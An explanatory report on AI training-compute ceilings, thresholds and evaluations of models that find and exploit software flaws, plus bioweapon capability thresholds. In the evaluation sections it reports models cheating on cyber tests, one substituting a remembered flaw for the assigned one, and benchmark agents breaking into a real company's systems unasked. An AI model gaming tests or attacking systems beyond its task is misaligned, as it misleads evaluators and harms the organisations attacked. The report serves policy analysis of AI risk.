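# Dangerous AI capabilities at training compute below transformative AI

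## Training compute, danger thresholds and the idea of a ceiling

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with decimals. The largest recent models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Lawmakers often use compute to identify the models that deserve attention, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable and it is easier to measure than the quality of a developer's data or methods.

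Some proposals would cap training compute. A compute ceiling is a maximum on the training compute of any new model, whether a law or treaty sets it or a shortage of chips imposes it. It is usually meant to prevent transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating most research. But a model might help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon well before any model can automate most research. If such abilities appear at amounts of compute that the ceiling permits, dangerous models could be trained even if no one exceeds the ceiling. Whether this happens depends on how a few amounts of training compute compare, and several of them are poorly known.

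### Counting the operations

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, the computer runs text through the model in tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A rule of thumb gives the cost:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

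The six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the adjustments takes roughly twice as much, 4 FLOP, because the computer has to trace the error back to both the parameters and the intermediate values that pass between the model's layers.

Meta published both of the numbers that the rule needs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

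6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database of training runs, lists the same figure and labels it high-precision.

For models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, the rule counts only the active ones. It also covers only the first and usually largest stage of training, and leaves out post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour and add skills. There is no agreed standard for what a compute total should include. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, most estimates count only the final run of the first stage, whereas the total under the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The same model can therefore have two legitimate totals, one above a legal threshold and one below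 it.

Most leading developers no longer publish training compute, or the parameter and token counts from which outsiders could calculate it. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates the figures that developers reported from those that Epoch estimated indirectly, and lists the indirect methods. If the hardware and the length of the run are known, one can multiply the speed of the chips by the time they ran. If the cost is known, one can estimate how much computing that money would have bought. If neither is known, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then uses that curve to estimate a new model's compute from its score. It then takes the median of the estimates from all the benchmarks.

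Epoch AI checked the last method by applying it to models with known compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's legal threshold. Several of the Claude, GPT and Gemini figures in Epoch's list rest on this method. Epoch does not trust it for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do much of their computation when they run rather than during training, and gives no estimates for them. Any claim about a recent closed model's training compute could be off by a factor of two to five, and sometimes more.

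### The legal lines and the largest known run

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to do extra testing and reporting. These duties have applied since August 2025. The United States has no federal threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the first compute threshold anywhere, but President Trump revoked it on taking office. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires their large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and is due to take effect in January 2027. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

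Developers may train as far above any of these thresholds as they like if they carry out the duties that follow, so none of them is a ceiling. Specialists also tend to defend using thresholds this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading developers, calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It says a compute threshold may miss smaller models with harmful abilities, may catch large harmless ones, and works best as a first filter. The legal article takes much the same position for a technical reason. A model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, but its ability to do particular tasks improves less smoothly. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then scores jumped. Some researchers attribute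 such jumps to the scoring, since a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual improvement. But for a dangerous ability the exact answer may be what counts, so this objection does not make the ability much easier to foresee. Errors of this kind are tolerable in a filter backed by other tests, but not in a ceiling used as the main protection.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 13 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, 50 times the EU threshold and five times the Californian one. Epoch also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, they reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and no developer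 has disclosed a figure that supports it, so "today's frontier" is best taken as a range from 5 × 10^26 to perhaps 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

A growing number of models exceed the compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first such model in its dataset was Grok-3, from February 2025.

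### How much compute would transformative AI take?

The best-known attempt at an answer is by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and used the human brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible at some finite cost. For most of the variants the estimate has this form:

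training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing the model does in one "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much information as a person does in a second. Cotra put it near 10^16 FLOP, ten times the central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, which Cotra put near 3 × 10^14. A model with P parameters needs K × P^α learning episodes, with α around 0.8. H is the length of one episode in subjective seconds, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. H might be a second for predicting the next word and years for learning to run a long research project.

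Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty, and because H multiplies everything else, any error in it changes the total by the same factor. The report therefore uses three versions, for short, medium and long horizons, and adds three cruder anchors. The table gives the median for each, as summarised by Epoch AI, and the probability Cotra assigned to it. The last column divides each median by 729, the total improvement that would result if methods improved threefold each year for six years. The reason for that rate is given below.

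| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Same, 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 5% | 10^25 |
| Short horizon (up to about 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 20% | 10^29 |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 10^30 |
| Medium horizon (up to about 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 4 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon (up to about 32 years) | 10^37 | 15% | 10^34 |
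| Evolution: what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 10^38 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low. She gave almost no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10^27 FLOP, arguing that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. The same argument now applies to larger training runs. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and did not transform the world, which is some evidence that transformative AI required more compute, at least with the methods of mid-2025.

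Cotra's median date for transformative AI, around 2050, now looks much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Relying mainly on a study of image classifiers, Cotra assumed that better methods would cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Epoch's later estimate was about 3. Combined with growth in compute itself, this means leading developers' effective compute has risen by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with 3.6 in the older forecasting models. Alexander also thinks the range of plausible anchors has narrowed. AI systems already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and many that take hours, without having been transformative, which is evidence against the short-horizon anchor. The long-horizon anchor looks unlikely because people rarely do work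 that cannot be split into pieces shorter than a year. That leaves the medium-horizon anchor, which is close to the middle of Cotra's original distribution.

With 2026 methods, the medium anchor still requires about 4 × 10^31 FLOP, some 8,000 times the extrapolated frontier. If compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold each year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 15 a year and closes in a little over three years. Alexander reports that a 2025 recalculation by John Crox reached a similar date by a different method. Crox put Epoch's growth rates into a related model by Tom Davidson, which moved the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence to 2030. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives Davidson's original requirement as 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Crox lowered that to about 10^32, reasoning that AI could already automate roughly 1 to 10%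 of the tasks in AI research. With 2026 methods, this is between 10^29 and 10^30 actual FLOP, depending on the year from which one counts the improvement.

Two recent estimates of the same kind differ by a factor of forty or more, and Cotra's anchors span 13 orders of magnitude. Part of the spread comes from uncertainty about H, and part from the assumed rate at which methods improve, because small yearly differences compound. Definitions also contribute, since AI that automates research could arrive well before AI that automates every job.

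Some forecasters put transformative AI even closer. Alexander describes a debate over arrival dates ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027 and the largest training run grows on trend until then, the run that produces it will use at most about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP, five times the extrapolated frontier. A ceiling would have to fall between the frontier and that figure, and the gap is about as large as the error the benchmark method can make in estimating a single model's compute.

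| Training compute (FLOP) | What lies there |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | A proposed ban, discussed later, on training above this amount |
| 10^25 | Line in the EU AI Act |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10^26 | Line in California's SB 53 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4, the largest known run |
| about 5 × 10^27 | Largest run at the end of 2026, if growth stayed on trend |
| about 2.5 × 10^28 | Upper bound if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027 |
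| 10^29 to 10^30 | Crox's requirement, at 2026 methods |
| about 4 × 10^31 | Cotra's medium-horizon median, at 2026 methods |

### Capability thresholds

No point on that scale marks where a model becomes dangerous, so developers use capability thresholds for that purpose. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do. Once a model can do it, the developer must add safeguards or stop. The Frontier Model Forum compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. A compute threshold is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. A risk threshold, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, is directly related to harm, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI the way aviation regulators can for aircraft. Capability thresholds lie between the two in both respects and have become the usual choice.

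OpenAI has two levels. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. The duty then applies during development as well, and until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be enough, it is to halt further development. Each level has a definition in three areas:

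- In cybersecurity, High means that the model removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. Critical means that, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a broad goal.
- In biology and chemistry, High means meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat, compared with what tools available in 2021 would have offered. Critical covers help that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and also a model that can do the whole technical job by itself.
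- In AI self-improvement, High means that the model is worth as much as a strong mid-career research engineer working for every OpenAI researcher. Critical means fully automated AI research, one sign of which would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their thresholds differently from OpenAI, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version of its policy left one to be decided later, and the February 2026 version dropped the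 category. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by outcome. A model reaches its cyber threshold when it gives enough uplift (help beyond what people would have had without it) to high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore have the capabilities OpenAI describes and still not reach Google DeepMind's threshold, if Google DeepMind judged the added harm too small.

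These differences had practical effects in April 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed its model as High and introduced the safeguards for that level. Anthropic's model did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold.

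Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders could check. For misuse, they start from expected harm (attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success) and ask how much of it AI adds. For cyberattack, they propose that a model needs stronger safeguards once it completes the 32-step attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. The test has to fix the number of trials, because 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate between 3% and 56%. It also has to fix how much text the model may generate, at 100 million tokens, because success rates keep rising as models are allowed more. For biology, they conclude that there is too little evidence to set a numerical threshold, since existing tests mostly measure knowledge and reveal little about the physical work. For the automation of AI research, they would look for a break in the trend of AI progress.

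The cyber trigger is the most solid part of this. The researchers also estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm. They set the attack volumes and success rates behind that estimate by judgement, and they left out everything AI does for defenders. They say the trigger does not depend on the dollar figure.

### When a ceiling fails

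Let D be the smallest amount of training compute that can produce a model with a particular dangerous ability, using the methods available at the time. Let C be the ceiling on training compute and T the amount that transformative AI needs. The ceiling's main purpose is to prevent transformative AI, which it does as long as C is below T. It fails to prevent the dangerous ability whenever D is below C, whatever the value of T. Suppose T is 10^29 FLOP, C is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can plan and carry out serious cyberattacks. If everyone obeys the ceiling, nobody builds transformative AI, but any developer with 10^26 FLOP available is still allowed to train the dangerous model.

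D differs from one ability to another, so a ceiling that works against one danger can fail against another. D can also depend on how people use the model. In the 32-step test, the same trained model succeeds more often when it may generate more text. Extra computing at the time of use (inference compute) can therefore replace some training compute, and a cap on training does not limit it.

A freeze sets the ceiling, C, at the compute of the largest model trained so far. If an existing model already has a dangerous ability, D for that ability is by definition at or below C, so a freeze cannot stop others from training a model with the same ability. It can only hold off dangers that need more compute than anyone has yet used. A cut sets C below today's frontier. In principle, it can keep new models from having dangerous abilities that current models have, provided C falls below D for each of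 them. But a cut on new training leaves the old models in existence. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone may already have downloaded its parameters.

Judging a freeze and judging a cut also require different evidence. If a model trained with X FLOP has a dangerous ability, then D is at most X, but finding out how far below X it lies requires testing for the ability in models trained with less compute. The upper bound is enough to argue against a freeze. Even a model whose training compute is secret can provide that evidence, because its compute must be at or below the frontier. Judging a cut to 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP requires a numerical estimate of D, and the developers of the most capable models no longer publish the figures needed to make one.

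A crossed threshold also may not put a firm bound on D, because developers sometimes treat a threshold as crossed when they cannot rule the danger out. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

D and T both fall as methods improve, while a ceiling written in FLOP stays fixed. With the medium-horizon figure of 4 × 10^31 FLOP for T and a freeze at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, T would fall to the ceiling in about eight years if methods kept improving threefold a year. Without the freeze, growing compute would meet the falling T in a little over three years. At the same rate of improvement, a D that is now ten times the ceiling would fall to it in about two years. Progress might slow under a freeze, however, because researchers use large amounts of compute to find better methods.

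## GPT-6 Astra and the discovery of unknown software flaws

In September 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first Critical rating it had given any of its own models. Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash a program, read protected data or take over the computer. A flaw still unknown to the software's maintainers is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it. Code that takes advantage of a flaw is called an exploit. Astra can find zero-days and write exploits for them with very little human help. Whether a compute ceiling could prevent this capability depends on how well the evidence supports the rating and on how much compute such a model needs.

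### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was also High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development. Because the duties for Critical models begin during development, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules.

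The August wording was precautionary, like OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5 in biology, but on 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI stated that it believed Astra met the threshold. A positive finding puts a firmer bound on the compute that the ability requires than a precautionary rating does.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, describing it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had deployed broadly. It withheld Astra's strongest cyber functions from ordinary users at launch, blocking exploit writing but allowing defensive work such as checking code for security problems, as Android Central reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Vetted defenders were to get more of these functions through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, Astra completes 2.4% of requests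 for demonstration exploits with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

A model is Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets given a broad goal.

A system is "hardened" if its makers have added defences that still protect it from attackers after one flaw is discovered. OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the first condition, and most of its published evidence concerns that condition.

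### OpenAI's own tests

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable software, a short description and the eventual fix, and tries to achieve the worst outcome, which is running code of its own choosing. OpenAI scored progress along 16 milestones, pooled five attempts at each flaw, and gave full marks if any attempt reached the last milestone. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

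OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. The flaws were already public, so Astra's training data could have included discussions of them. One attempt supported this suspicion. Astra failed to exploit the flaw in the task, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead.

OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. With Daybreak Blue access, Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while generating far less text. It also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorized because even the maintainers did not know of them. OpenAI is reporting both flaws to the maintainers.

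ExploitGym tests models on 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 and in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. It gives no credit for partial progress, and a success counts only if the exploit works through the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central. On SRE-Bench, the model has to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved almost all of the tasks, though it is unlikely to have seen the programs before because they come from 19 pieces of privately written software. Sandbox Bench consists of 22 challenges that OpenAI built from components like those in its internal systems. All but one involve a zero-day, and Astra solved ten of the 22.

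The strongest evidence comes from two longer laboratory tests. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and a few standard tools. Astra also had web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra took 29 hours to develop an exploit for one target, a browser. The exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that version, which took another 12 hours.

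The second target was the kernel of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra could give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Such an exploit is useful only to an attacker who can already run a program on the machine. OpenAI gave two slightly different accounts of this test. On 1 September it said that Astra combined several flaws, but in the system card two days later it said that Astra used one of several flaws it had found.

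These tests show that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in at least two well-defended products with almost no steering. They provide weaker evidence that it can do so in "many", as OpenAI's definition requires. OpenAI withholds the products' names and configurations because some copies may still be unpatched. That is a sensible reason, but it means outsiders cannot judge how hardened the targets were.

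### Irregular's results

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI on a separate evaluation. Its largest suite, FrontierCyber, gives the model goals to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared routes in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's successes included finding a zero-day in a widely deployed database system, which would let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. The table compares four of the tests.

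| Test | Run by | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | Understand compiled programs (four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Exploit components like OpenAI's own | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Reach a security goal on real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Carry out an attack with many stages | 27% | 59% |

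Irregular grouped the FrontierCyber challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but the groupings only roughly matched Astra's results. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard, and none of the seven in the top group, Elite.

Irregular also observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is hard to reconcile with a rating defined in terms of hardened systems. In one of its browser challenges the sandbox was off, so the exploit Astra found there would not compromise an ordinary browser without a second one. Differences in effort may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI's browser run took 41 hours with dozens of agents available, and OpenAI regards every such test as a lower bound, since longer runs or better prompting could reveal more capability. Even so, the outside evidence supports a weaker claim than OpenAI's, namely that Astra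 often breaks real products and sometimes, with a great deal of computing, well-defended ones.

### Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier landmark

An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had similar abilities. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user told it to. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for a serious exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but through Project Glasswing it gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software.

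Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvement in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, developers cannot easily make a model better at programming without also making it better at attacking software.

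The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, independently evaluated Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI also ran the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that Anterola and colleagues later used for their proposed trigger, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems along the way.

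Within weeks, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. (It lists GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10 on the company network, one more success than in the figure Anterola and colleagues used.) Ten attempts are too few to distinguish three successes from six with confidence, but the earlier version had failed to finish the industrial network.

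AISI tracks the trend using a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks the model completes 80% of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. AISI's suite has only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so it is unclear how far the models exceeded the trend.

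The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls it simply untrue that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and blames journalists for repeating Anthropic's publicity. He may be right about finding flaws, since Anthropic itself concedes that generally available models already find large numbers of them, though not the most sophisticated ones. The measurements in Mythos Preview's favour mostly concern building an exploit and completing many steps in sequence after a flaw is found, and AISI's results on those tasks do not rely on Anthropic's claims.

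Any lead Astra had was short. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four closed models on public release had by then finished the company network, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 finished it in 1 of 10, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It was much weaker at writing exploits. On ExploitBench it never managed to run its own code, whereas the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. That average predates Astra and counts only complete exploits rather than the best of five attempts, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's 100%.

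### From an exploit to a catastrophe

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra address three catastrophes in particular: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack that disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Each involves a working exploit, but an attacker also has to get into the right network, stay there while defenders try to remove them, and turn control of some computers into large-scale damage.

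The published tests cover little of this. In AISI's simulated networks, the attacker starts inside, there are no defenders, and a model loses nothing by setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has a way in. OpenAI ran its browser and kernel tests in a laboratory, also without active defenders. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a success does not always mean that the model did what the test was meant to measure.

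Other errors lead tests to understate what models can do. AISI capped its network attacks at 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the cap. In at least one case, agents running the ExploitGym evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI states that Astra was not involved. The attack shows that the skills in these benchmarks also work against a live company, but it is not evidence of harm on a catastrophic scale.

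The main argument for calm is that whoever can find a flaw can also fix it. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to automated testing tools that feed programs random input until something breaks. Those tools helped attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of making software safer. They expect the same of language models in the long run, since software developers can use a model to remove flaws before the code ships. In the short run, they think attackers could have the advantage if AI developers release such models carelessly.

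Project Glasswing gives both halves of that prediction some support. In their first month the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and there the work slowed down at each stage:

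- Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws that it estimated to be serious.
- Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real and 62% were confirmed as serious.
- Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by late May.
- Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530.

Schneier finds the low number of patches odd and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic had already said that most of the flaws were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing them, that some fixes go unannounced, and that volunteer maintainers are overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. If that is the explanation, finding flaws has become easy while fixing them still takes scarce human time, which favours attackers for as long as it lasts. Companies that fix their own code move faster. Customers of an Anthropic security product used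 a weaker, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In June Anthropic began extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Defenders also have only a limited time before attackers can run comparable models without restrictions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open-weight models match closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI adds that the 4 to 7 month figure does not predict how soon open models will repeat the jump Mythos Preview made.

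### An upper bound on the compute

OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute, though the system card describes the kinds of data and the use of reinforcement learning. Astra cannot have used more compute than the largest training run so far. So D, the least compute that can produce a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in some hardened software, is no higher than today's frontier. Freezing training compute at that level would not prevent another model with Astra's abilities.

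Mythos Preview may tighten the bound, because it cannot have used more compute than the largest training run of its time. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they had reached about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP by April 2026. It is not known whether GPT-6 Astra or Mythos Preview used more than Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a compute ceiling set at the largest publicly known run might have excluded both models or neither.

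These results do not establish a minimum training compute. Opus 4.6 was weak at writing exploits, which would help to locate the minimum if its compute and that of Mythos Preview were public, but the jump between them could have come from a larger training run, better post-training or both. The newer version of Mythos Preview also outperformed the first within weeks, so counting only the main training run could miss part of what produced the ability. Some of the ability also came from compute spent while the model was in use. Astra's browser exploit took 41 hours of work with up to 64 helpers, and a less capable model with a larger budget might get some of the way there. Finding out how low D is requires testing much smaller models with known training compute, such as gpt-oss-120b, on the same flaws.

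## Claude models and the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI could test Astra's hacking by letting it attack real software in a laboratory. Nobody can test help with biological or chemical weapons that way, because a successful test would produce a weapon. Developers have experts grade a model's help, have people write plans with and without it, and give it sets of questions. They use the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has published a good deal of this evidence. Since May 2025 it has protected its strongest models as if they could help people make known weapons. Throughout 2026 it has held that none of them reaches its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

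### "Cannot rule out" and "has"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company's tests could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help. The protections include programs called classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, vetting of users who want exemptions, and security against theft of the model's parameters. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, stayed under lighter protections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) calls Sonnet 4 noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry than the company's later flagship, Opus 4.6.

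CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, concerns help for people with at most a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic treats its leading models as meeting this threshold because, in its tests, they combine knowledge from several fields and give specific, usable information that could save even experts substantial time. It does not claim to have proved that they meet it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is inconsistent about whether that model does. In the summary, Anthropic states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed chapter it calls this a conservative assumption and concludes only that the model "may cross" the threshold.

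The uncertainty could last, because Anthropic has little reason under its rules to resolve it. Once the protections for a threshold are in place, the company may spend less effort on establishing whether a model has crossed it. This is sensible, since blocking some conversations unnecessarily is less harmful than leaving a dangerous model unprotected, which could lead to deaths. But the fact that CB-1 protections have been in place for eighteen months does not show that a novice with Claude could succeed.

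### A new definition of CB-2

Until the spring of 2026, a model had CB-2 capabilities if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published in April, acknowledges that this wording, read literally, already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make almost any researcher more productive. Anthropic said it had meant much greater help, comparable to having a world-leading expert always on call, and would probably revise the text.

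Anthropic was using the new wording by June, when it released Mythos 5, and its *Risk Report* (2026) of August lists the wording among the changes to its policy. A model now has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. In practice, the model would have to enable a well-resourced team to do all the work, from design to use, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

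The revision dropped the comparison with COVID-19, so a smaller catastrophe can now count, but it otherwise made the threshold harder to reach. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents closely, objects to this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complaining that the new version considers only the replacement of scarce experts and excludes other ways a model could contribute. A model that made an already expert team much faster, for example, might not replace anyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic accepts, in the August report, that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors without meeting the new threshold, which is close to saying that they meet the old one.

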